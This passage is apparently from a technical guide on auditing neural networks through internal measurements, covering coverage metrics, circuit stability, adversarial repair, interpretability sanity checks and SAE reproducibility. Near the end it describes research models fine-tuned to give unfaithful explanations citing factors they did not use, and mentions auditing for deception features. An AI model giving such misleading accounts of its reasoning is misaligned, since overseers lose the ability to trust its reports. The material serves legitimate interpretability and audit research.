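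The score also depends on correlations between neurons. If two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, an offset of (1, 1) scores about 1.05 and an offset of (1, −1) scores 20. In the second case, each neuron's value is ordinary by itself, but two neurons that normally rise and fall together have moved in opposite directions. Accounting for correlations requires a lot of reference data. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix estimated from the data has no inverse unless the reference set contains more than 4,096 inputs.

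A large distance means that an input is unfamiliar at that layer, but the classifier may still label it correctly. Assuming that a small distance means a correct answer is more dangerous. Suppose a hospital's only scanner also appeared in the training data. Every X-ray there would have a small distance in the hip-fracture model that relied on scanner type, even though scanner type no longer helped to predict fractures. A distance computed for one image at a time cannot detect a change in how often fractures occur with that scanner.

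Software testers use a similar score, called *surprise adequacy*, to choose test inputs. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the underlying idea that good tests should be surprising compared with the training data. One version uses kernel density estimation to estimate how likely an input's activations are, given those seen in training. A tester with thousands of unlabelled images and the budget to label a few hundred could start with those whose activations are least likely.

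The tester could also start with the images on which the classifier is least confident, which requires no activations. The tester needs a labelled sample to choose between the two rankings. Suppose the sample contains 100 errors, and reviewing the 200 least confident images finds 60 of them, while reviewing the 200 most surprising finds 50. The surprise ranking might still be useful if most of its 50 errors are ones that the classifier made confidently. If nearly all of them are also among the 60, using the activations has added almost nothing. An auditor can't predict which outcome will occur from the Mahalanobis formula or the definition of surprise, so an auditor who reports a distance should also report this comparison.

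### Coverage as a measure of test quality

Unlike surprise scores, which describe single inputs, coverage scores describe a whole set of tests. In ordinary software, code coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests run, so a low figure means much of the program is untested. Code coverage is nearly useless for neural networks because almost every input runs the same code.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron counts as covered if its output, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within its layer, exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

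neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / number of neurons

Suppose a network has four neurons, and two tests produce outputs of (0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0). Coverage is 50% if the threshold t is 0.5 and 75% if t is 0.25. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, the 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. By analogy with untested code in software, the remaining neurons could contain undetected faults, so generating tests to activate them seemed sensible.

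In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They took two standard attacks and added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity. By varying the settings, they generated 2,095 test suites containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks that read digits, recognise objects or steer cars. They then correlated coverage with how often the attacks succeeded, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread.

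| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more defects (successful attacks) | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking inputs | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces evenly spread predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising coverage was therefore more likely to make a test suite worse than better. A plausible reason is that an attack can change an input only slightly, and any of that change used to activate idle neurons can't be used to fool the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using coverage as the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless. Their "defects" are all adversarial, so the result is weaker evidence about natural faults.

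Earlier evidence for coverage showed that adding adversarial examples to a test suite tends to raise its coverage. This doesn't mean that raising coverage finds adversarial examples, and direct attacks seem to be the better way to find them. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided tests with attacks that follow the gradient. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the coverage-guided tests were less effective at uncovering defects.

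Researchers have since proposed many replacements. Some divide each neuron's range on the training data into sections and count the sections the tests reach, or count values outside that range. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) drops the thresholds and introduces Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely a layer's activations vary across the tests. For a layer with m neurons, NLC sums the absolute values of all entries in the covariance matrix and divides by m². The network's total is the sum over its layers.

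*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC isn't a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron values of 10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with values of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to ignore any test that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests with values of 5 and −5 come first, because all four count, and 100 if they come last, because those two are ignored.

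In experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing, and a single layer with large activations can dominate the total. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead of the sum of its entries, since the determinant reflects how the neurons vary together. They acknowledge that this would not solve the problems with order and stopping.

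The newer criteria also do poorly at finding errors in language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven criteria, including NLC, on models ranging from BERT to a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Alterations to a text that caused a wrong classification added only 0.32% more coverage than alterations that left the answer unchanged, so coverage was responding to the newness of the text rather than to the model's errors. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial texts produced 3.35% or 4.56% more of them (the paper gives both figures).

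Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 configurations it correctly reflected how widely the test inputs were spread, and in 30 of 33 how evenly they represented the categories. But an auditor can often check that balance by counting labels. Coverage may be a reasonable way to detect a repetitive test set, but so far it has offered little beyond direct attacks for finding faults.

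### Stable circuits as a sign of generalisation

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) considers how the network reaches its answer, which distance and coverage do not measure. It proposes that a model is more likely to generalise if it uses the same circuit for different versions of a task. A model that adds numbers by one method should cope with longer numbers, but one that has learned a separate method for each length will have no method for lengths it has not learned.

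Sun doesn't cut the circuit down to a fixed set of components, which avoids having to choose a cut-off. Every connection e in the network gets an importance score, which is the average change in performance when the analyst ablates it:

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(full model)]

L is the chosen measure of performance. To compare two versions of a task, Sun ranks all the connections by importance for each version and computes Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. For example, if the rankings of four connections are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 3, then ρ is 0.8. A model's stability on a task is the average ρ over pairs of versions. If there are several ways of dividing the task into versions, stability is the lowest of the averages.

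The first experiment used Gemma 2 2B, which has over 79,000 connections by Sun's count, and 64 kinds of addition problem, one for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits. A model that had learned addition should use similar circuits for both orders of the same two numbers, since the answer is the same. But when Sun grouped problems whose circuits had a ρ of at least 0.6, sums with the longer number first and sums with the longer number second fell into different groups. On 1,000 problems of each kind, the model also tended to be more accurate with the longer number first, and in some cases swapping the numbers changed its accuracy by more than 20%.

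The grouping depends on the cut-off, since at 0.4 all 64 kinds fall into one group and near 1 each forms its own group. A separate analysis that didn't use a cut-off found similar clusters, so the groups are probably real.

A second experiment shows why stability is hard to use as a score. Sun gave the model phi-1.5 logical expressions with and without parentheses. Parentheses do not affect the value of an expression that contains only "not", but the model used significantly different circuits for the two forms, and adding parentheses lowered its accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the correct answer, so the model should process the two forms differently. It did, and its accuracy held up. Judging whether a change of circuit is a good or bad sign therefore requires already understanding the task.

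"Predictions" is also too strong a word for these results, because Sun needed eight-digit sums to compute the circuit for eight-digit sums. Anyone who has those sums can run the model on them and count the mistakes, which takes less computation and gives the accuracy directly. The circuits may help explain the gap between the two orders of addition, but testing all 64 kinds would have found it. The main experiments include no comparison with a forecast made from outputs.

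A real forecast would use circuits from short sums to predict accuracy on longer ones before anyone measured it. It would have to beat simpler predictions, such as extending the trend in accuracy from one to four digits, or using the model's average confidence on the longer sums. A test across many models would check whether circuit stability still helps identify the ones that fail once accuracy on short sums is known.

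Sun also found that having two larger models reason step by step raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability on questions about sport. The "versions" of the task here were random fifths of the same dataset, so, as Sun acknowledges, the score measures how much the estimated circuit varies between samples. This is closer to checking whether the measurement is repeatable than to testing generalisation.

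### Repairing a network against attacks

Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProv*, use internal measurements to make a network more robust instead of predicting where it will fail. Their system works in four steps:

1. **Record a graph for each input.** The nodes are the neurons that the input activates, with their activation values, and the edges are the weights between them.
2. **Compare ordinary and attacked inputs.** For each node, compute its average activation and how often it is active in each group. Then train a second network to tell the two kinds of graph apart, and use attribution to find the nodes and edges it relied on.
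3. **Propose edits.** Silence any node that is active only under attack. Move other suspicious nodes from their current value a towards r, a typical value on ordinary inputs, using a′ = a − α(a − r).
4. **Keep the edits that help.** Score each edit by adding its effect on ordinary accuracy to its average effect on accuracy under attack, and discard edits that score zero or less.

Setting α = 1, which replaces a with r, worked best. The edit is then much like the mean ablation described earlier, with the average taken over ordinary inputs. It needs no retraining and does not change the weights.

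The table gives some of the results. FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR are attacks that use the network's gradients, and Bit-Flip alters the recorded behaviour of malicious software until the detector classifies it as harmless.

| Network | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | FGSM | 5.9% → 73.1% | 97.7% → 97.1% |
| Malware detector | Bit-Flip | 52.6% → 87.9% | 95.4% → 95.0% |
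| Photo classifier (ResNet18) | PGD | 3.1% → 63.3% | 87.9% → 84.7% |
| Photo classifier (ResNet18) | APGD-DLR | 4.1% → 26.3% | 87.9% → 85.5% |

For the digit classifier, the score in step 4 is 67.2 − 0.6 = 66.6. The formula gives equal weight to ordinary and attacked inputs, so a change that lost 5 points on ordinary inputs and gained 6 under attack would raise the score, even though it would make a rarely attacked system worse overall.

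The edits reduced ordinary accuracy slightly for the digit classifier and the malware detector, and more for the photo classifier. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe the photo classifier's loss as 1–2%, but their results show losses of 1.9 to 3.5 points, depending on the attack. They also had to add a separate detector to flag photographs that look like attacks, and applied the edits only to those, so the gains on photographs depend partly on the detector.

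The effect of combining DeepProv with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples, depended on the classifier. On the photo classifier, DeepProv alone reached 63.3% against PGD and adversarial training alone reached 35.2%. Combining them gave 45.2%, so adding adversarial training to DeepProv made the result worse. On the digit classifier, each method alone reached about 74% against PGD, and the combination reached 92.1%.

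A repair fitted to one attack sometimes works against another. Edits chosen using FGSM raised the digit classifier's accuracy against PGD from 3.5% to 73.8%, while those chosen using APGD-DLR raised it only to 6.2%. Edits chosen using SPSA, an attack that needs only the network's outputs, made the classifier worse against two other attacks.

Two further tests would make the gains easier to interpret. The first is to run new attacks against the repaired network. Fixing a node at a constant value blocks gradients from passing through it, so a gradient-based attack may fail for lack of those gradients even if the network is no more robust. The second is to run step 4 on randomly chosen nodes. That step keeps whichever edits improve measured accuracy, so it might find useful edits even among random candidates. Only gains beyond those can be attributed to the activation graphs.

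DeepProv suggests that its method could also reduce unfairness. It reports that a network that predicts income had different activation patterns for men and women, and was 83% accurate for men and 91% accurate for women. But it doesn't attempt a repair, and the accuracy gap was visible without the graphs.

### What to record in a robustness audit

Results like these are easy to misread if a report gives only the headline gain. Owotogbe and colleagues compiled a list of 44 requirements for robustness audits, 43 from a review of 74 studies and one from comments by practitioners. In a survey of 128 practitioners, 81% of the ratings indicated agreement with the requirements. This support is modest because about four in five respondents had three years' experience or less in assessing robustness, and nobody has yet evaluated the list in real audits. But most of the requirements are sensible, and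 several are directly relevant to internal measurements.

An auditor should first state the exact claim, the part of the system it covers, the changes to test, the changes left out and the result that would count as a pass. The auditor should then record the tools, versions and settings. For an activation distance, the settings should include at least the layer, the reference set and the cut-off. If the auditor couldn't inspect the weights, the logs or a component from another company, they should explain in the report how this limits the conclusion.

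Applied to DeepProv's SPSA repair of the digit classifier, the main entries might look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The edits raise accuracy under the SPSA attack |
| Conditions | Changes to the image of at most 0.3; the attacker sees only outputs |
| Result | 4.1% → 87.5% (another table in the paper gives 13.1% as the starting point) |
| Cost on ordinary images | 97.7% → 95.9% |
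| Effect on other attacks | APGD-DLR: 40.6% → 25.2%; Square: 38.4% → 27.6% |
| Not covered | Blur, poor lighting and other natural changes |

The result in the fifth row changes the conclusion about the repair. A developer who expects only SPSA attacks might accept it, but one who doesn't know which attack to expect probably shouldn't.

Owotogbe and colleagues also ask auditors to look for the causes of a failure, such as a shortcut, and to support any claimed cause with tests. A record of a suspicious neuron should therefore include the ablation or altered input used to test its role, and the result.

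The auditor should state what would trigger a new assessment, such as retraining, a new kind of attack or a change in how people use the system. After retraining, the reference set and cut-off used for an activation distance may no longer apply, even if accuracy stays the same. Logs should record the inputs, outputs, settings and model version, so that after a failure an investigator can run the same input through the same network and measure the activations again.

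## Checking that a measurement is real and repeatable

Good records let an investigator repeat a measurement exactly, but repeating it exactly also repeats any mistakes. In a well-known warning from brain imaging, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods that were common at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity apparently predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

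*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI interpretability has a similar problem. It cites studies in which attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods such as circuit discovery gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so what the explanations describe must come from the data, the architecture or the method. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple probe on a randomly initialised BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance.

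### Treating an explanation as an estimate

The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state what the explanation is supposed to predict, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured its errors. They should then report how much the result varies with choices such as the dataset or random seed, and which rival hypotheses the explanation outperforms.

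One rival hypothesis is that an untrained network would have given the same result. To test it, the analyst applies the whole method to B randomised copies of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies scores as high, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, p can be as low as 1/101, or 0.0099.

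*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared three kinds of probe on trained networks with the same probes on 100 random copies. Sentiment probes did better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies. Part-of-speech probes did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The third kind of probe used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For this test, the random copies kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in every layer. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the last random layer still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained network's final layers did clearly better than those on the random ones.

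A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. For example, a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech, and much of that information survives random layers. Failure only undermines the claim that the network learned to compute the property, which an auditor who just wants a working detector may not need.

Different controls rule out different explanations for a probe's accuracy, so a report should name the control used. Keeping the trained embeddings but randomizing the later layers shows what those layers add. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do by fitting chance patterns.

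Comparison with random networks can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained network. Suppose components A and B each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. But if the analyst sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1 and the B-only circuit wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the A-only circuit, which leaves the circuit with both. Without such tests, an honest report would list every circuit that fits.

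*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but their methods were too different for a direct comparison.

### Random networks and random features

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on randomised versions of them. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. A judge then used each label to decide whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random embedding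 every time it appeared.

Most features of the random networks responded to one or a few words. One was active on "small", for example, and got a label about adjectives of size. Labels can therefore score well whenever words have consistent representations, even if the network has learned nothing else. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the average label score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores can't show whether SAEs find anything extra in trained networks.

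*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). One version fixed the feature directions at random values, another fixed the encoder at random values, and a third let training adjust the directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The paper reports that these baselines matched ordinary SAEs on label scores (0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs), on detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

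"Matched" overstates how well the fully random versions did. With fixed random directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62. The third version did much better, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something learned from the data, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Partial learning could therefore explain much of the third version's success.

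The result for single-feature detection is harder to dismiss, because at one setting the SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They also tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Each design accounted for 71% of the variance. The top-k design recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

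### Control tasks for probes

Flexible probes can learn a task by themselves, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, kept that tag the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The network can't have learned the random tags, so the probe can only succeed by memorising words. They defined the probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

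| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe was 0.1 points better on the real tags and 21.6 points better on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the network. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language model ELMo than on the second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because each word is easier to identify there.

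Control tasks also have flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own type of probe was 74% accurate on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The probe probably did well on random tags because they still depend on the word, and activations contain the word's identity. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than for measuring what a network encodes.

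*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces probe accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorises a lot needs more bits, even if it is accurate. This measure was stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy wasn't.

### Searching thousands of features

An auditor using an SAE can easily make the error described in the salmon study. Suppose the auditor compares 16,000 features between faulty and normal answers, and counts a difference as significant if one that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If no feature is connected to the fault, about 16,000 × 0.05 = 800 will pass anyway. If 100 features are connected and all of them pass, about 795 of the other 15,900 will pass too, so nearly nine in ten of the features that pass will be false positives.

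The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/16,000, or about 0.000003, which limits the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. Many weak but real effects will also fail to meet this threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected share of false positives among the features kept, provided that the tests are independent or correlated in certain ways. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/16,000, and keeps every feature up to that position. At the 100th position, the cut-off is about 0.0003, which is 100 times the Bonferroni threshold.

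An auditor can also use the first half of the data to find, say, the ten strongest features and the second half to test only those ten, with a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of each effect's size, because chance usually inflates the scores of features chosen for scoring high. Answers to the same prompt should stay in the same half, or the test won't be independent. Strict thresholds require more data, so bias probes will need larger samples than those given earlier.

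The random-copy test also needs care in large searches. With 100 copies, no feature can have a p-value below 0.0099, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 16,000 features would take 319,999 copies. It is better to repeat the entire search on each control and compare the best score from the real data with the best from each control. If the controls are shuffled labels, this doesn't require training any new SAEs.

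These checks do not protect against confounding. In the study of patient messages described at the start, most of the hazardous cases came from a different source than most of the harmless ones. Features that detect the source would therefore pass any correction, and pass again on new data with the same mixture of sources. Exposing these features requires comparing hazardous and harmless cases from the same source.

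### Training the same autoencoder again

Some features depend on the random weights an SAE started from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in these starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs for the highest average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B.

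As more SAEs were trained, the share of features unique to one SAE fell only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87. The feature it was paired with in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different label.

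Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in another run. The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The average may be this high partly because the SAEs were relatively small, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with fewer features overlap more between runs.

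Removing the stable features damaged the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features activate less often. Labels for unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. As a group, the unstable features still covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise, but each SAE divided that region up differently.

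An auditor can train a few extra SAEs and check whether the feature behind a finding reappears. A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that it will. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens from the same model. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was almost as good as with 500 million, but only 2% of features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

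### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits vary too, but different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple copying task in five Pythia models. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. The researchers ran the circuit-finding method ACDC on sequences of rare tokens, common tokens, two groups of intermediate frequency, and a mixture. Three runs per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

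ACDC seems to have found different circuits for different token groups because several routes were interchangeable, and small differences in the inputs changed which ones it selected. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones and used different connections, as they might if the models copied rare tokens in a separate way. But when the researchers tested every circuit on every group, connections that appeared only in one group's circuit improved performance on the other groups as well. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same group also produced different circuits.

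A finding of "no difference" is convincing only if the test can detect a difference when there is one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the researchers' procedure detected the difference. On the copying task, it could still have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. It also couldn't detect specialisation among features inside a component.

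The usual way of scoring circuits would have hidden much of this. It keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections that ACDC selected.

The addition experiment described earlier, which found different circuits for the two orders of the same numbers, needs a similar test. The model's accuracy also differed between the two orders, so its method may differ too, but running each circuit on the other order would be better evidence. An auditor who finds different circuits for men's and women's names should likewise run each circuit on the other set of names before claiming that the model processes them differently.

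### Label scores that change with the sample

Automatic label scores depend on the text the analyst uses, the passages the labelling model sees, the model that writes the label and the label's wording. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied these choices one at a time and rescored the same features. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. If scores have a variance of 0.01 between features and 0.03 between runs on the same feature, the correlation is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or more as good.

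The table gives this consistency for detection scores, described earlier, and for simulation scores, which measure how well a model predicts each token's activation from the label.

| What changed | Detection: Pythia-160M | Detection: Apertus-8B | Simulation: Pythia-160M | Simulation: Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Random draw of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
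| Labelling model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Rewording a label made little difference, but drawing a new random set of passages changed individual features' scores almost completely. This change was not visible in the averages, as the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections. But the ten highest-scoring features were mostly different with each new draw, overlapping about as much as they would by chance. Choosing an SAE's "most interpretable" features from a single draw is therefore largely random.

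Low consistency across text collections is less worrying, because a feature for programming code should score differently on GitHub than on Wikipedia. But that can't explain why the top ten also changed between two collections of general web text.

Averaging several draws would make the scores more consistent. By the standard formula for averaging independent measurements, raising the detection score's consistency to 0.75 would take about 14 draws per feature on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. The random draw can also distort comparisons of SAE designs. It accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while the SAE design accounted for less than 7%.

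### Matched random edits

Interventions need controls as well, because a large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, fine-tuned three language models on invented clinical notes, then tried to stop the models from revealing the names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses in the notes. They tested three layers per model on each of the four types of data, which gave 36 cases. In each case, they chose the SAE feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the true data. They then subtracted twice the feature's contribution, which reverses the contribution instead of removing it.

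For comparison, they made edits of the same size at the same tokens in random directions. A case passed if it met three conditions:

- The edit lowered the average log-probability of the true data by at least 0.3.
- It pushed the true tokens down the model's ranking of possible tokens. The researchers added up log₂(rank) over the tokens and required an increase of at least 1, such as one token falling from first place to second.
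- On both measures, its effect was at least five times that of the random edits.

Seventeen of the 36 cases met the first condition, which is the usual standard in this field, but only one met all three. Requiring an effect only twice that of the random edits would have raised that number to three.

The successful case was for names in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where random edits had almost no effect. The model's scores on three tests of medical and general knowledge changed by at most one point, while edits for names in two of the failed cases lowered scores by 12 to 34 points. This case also shows that the conditions can be met. By contrast, in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, random edits suppressed the true name more than edits to the chosen feature did in all 50 test examples. Reporting only that suppressing the feature reduced leaks of names would have been true but misleading, since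 random edits reduced them more.

The type of random edit also matters. Activations usually hardly vary along a random direction, so the network may barely react to an edit in that direction. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE. In an early layer of Llama, the feature chosen for names suppressed names much more strongly than the random directions did, but 14 of the 20 other features suppressed them more strongly still. An auditor who tested only random directions would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the chosen feature.

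### How much evidence a feature needs

The amount of checking should depend on the claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for four kinds of claim about SAE features:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | Selected examples that activate it | The label predicts activity on new examples, both positive and negative | The label survives near misses and counterexamples, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
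| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | It works in new settings, its probabilities are accurate, the baseline had the same information, and checks rule out confounding and leaked data |
| The feature is part of a mechanism | It is active at the right time, or behaviour changes in a test without proper controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Changes to the input's meaning agree with the edit, and tests rule out reconstruction error and other pathways |
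| The feature can control behaviour | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities measured | It beats equally well-tuned alternatives, and tests cover robustness, side effects and whether the effect lasts |

By this scale, the 16 personal-data edits that passed only on log-probability are weak evidence that their features are part of a mechanism. The successful Llama edit is moderate evidence, since nobody tested other pathways. The table doesn't cover seed stability. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that finding a feature again with a different seed doesn't confirm what the feature means.

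Defenders of SAEs can reply that an imperfect set of features may still suggest good hypotheses, and several critics agree. Paulo and Belrose describe SAE features as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of what the model uses, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements.

This reply is convincing when a separate test follows. OpenAI found its "toxic persona" feature by searching a single SAE, then tested the feature's effect by steering. The steering evidence would hold even if another SAE never produced the same feature, but it doesn't show whether such searches are worth the effort compared with simpler methods.

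The reply is much weaker when the audit's conclusion depends on the list of features being complete. Suppose an auditor finds no feature for deception in one SAE and reports that the model doesn't represent deception. On Llama 3 8B, a second SAE would share only about 30% of the first one's features, and a deception feature could easily be among those found only by the second.

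## Testing whether measurements improve the final decision

A measurement can pass every check in the last section and still not improve an audit, because the model's answers may already contain the same information or the auditor may draw the wrong conclusion from the measurement. A test of usefulness therefore has to include the task the measurement is meant to help with, such as finding or repairing a fault. It also has to compare the measurement with a simpler method. For example, if auditors with an internal tool find the fault in 60% of models, the tool has helped only if they would have found it less often by spending the same effort questioning the models.

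Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the *elicitation confounder*: a tool that reads activations may get credit for something that a well-chosen question would also have revealed. They prove a limit on what such a tool can add when the task is to predict a model's yes-or-no answer to a new input. For the best possible predictor, the gain in accuracy is never negative and never more than

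√(I / 2)

where I is the information, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool's output provides about the answer beyond the new input, the model's earlier answers and its explanations. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the model's explanations already contain everything in the tool's output, I is 0 and the tool can't help, however accurate it is.

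Real auditors predict less accurately than the best possible predictor. A tool may help them notice something they overlooked in the model's answers, or it may distract them, so only an experiment can show its effect.

### Recovering a hidden rule

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of the small language model Gemma 2 2B. Each copy made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a hidden rule to ten input fields, such as price and colour. Each rule used one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to cite fields that weren't in the rule, and a third learned only to answer.

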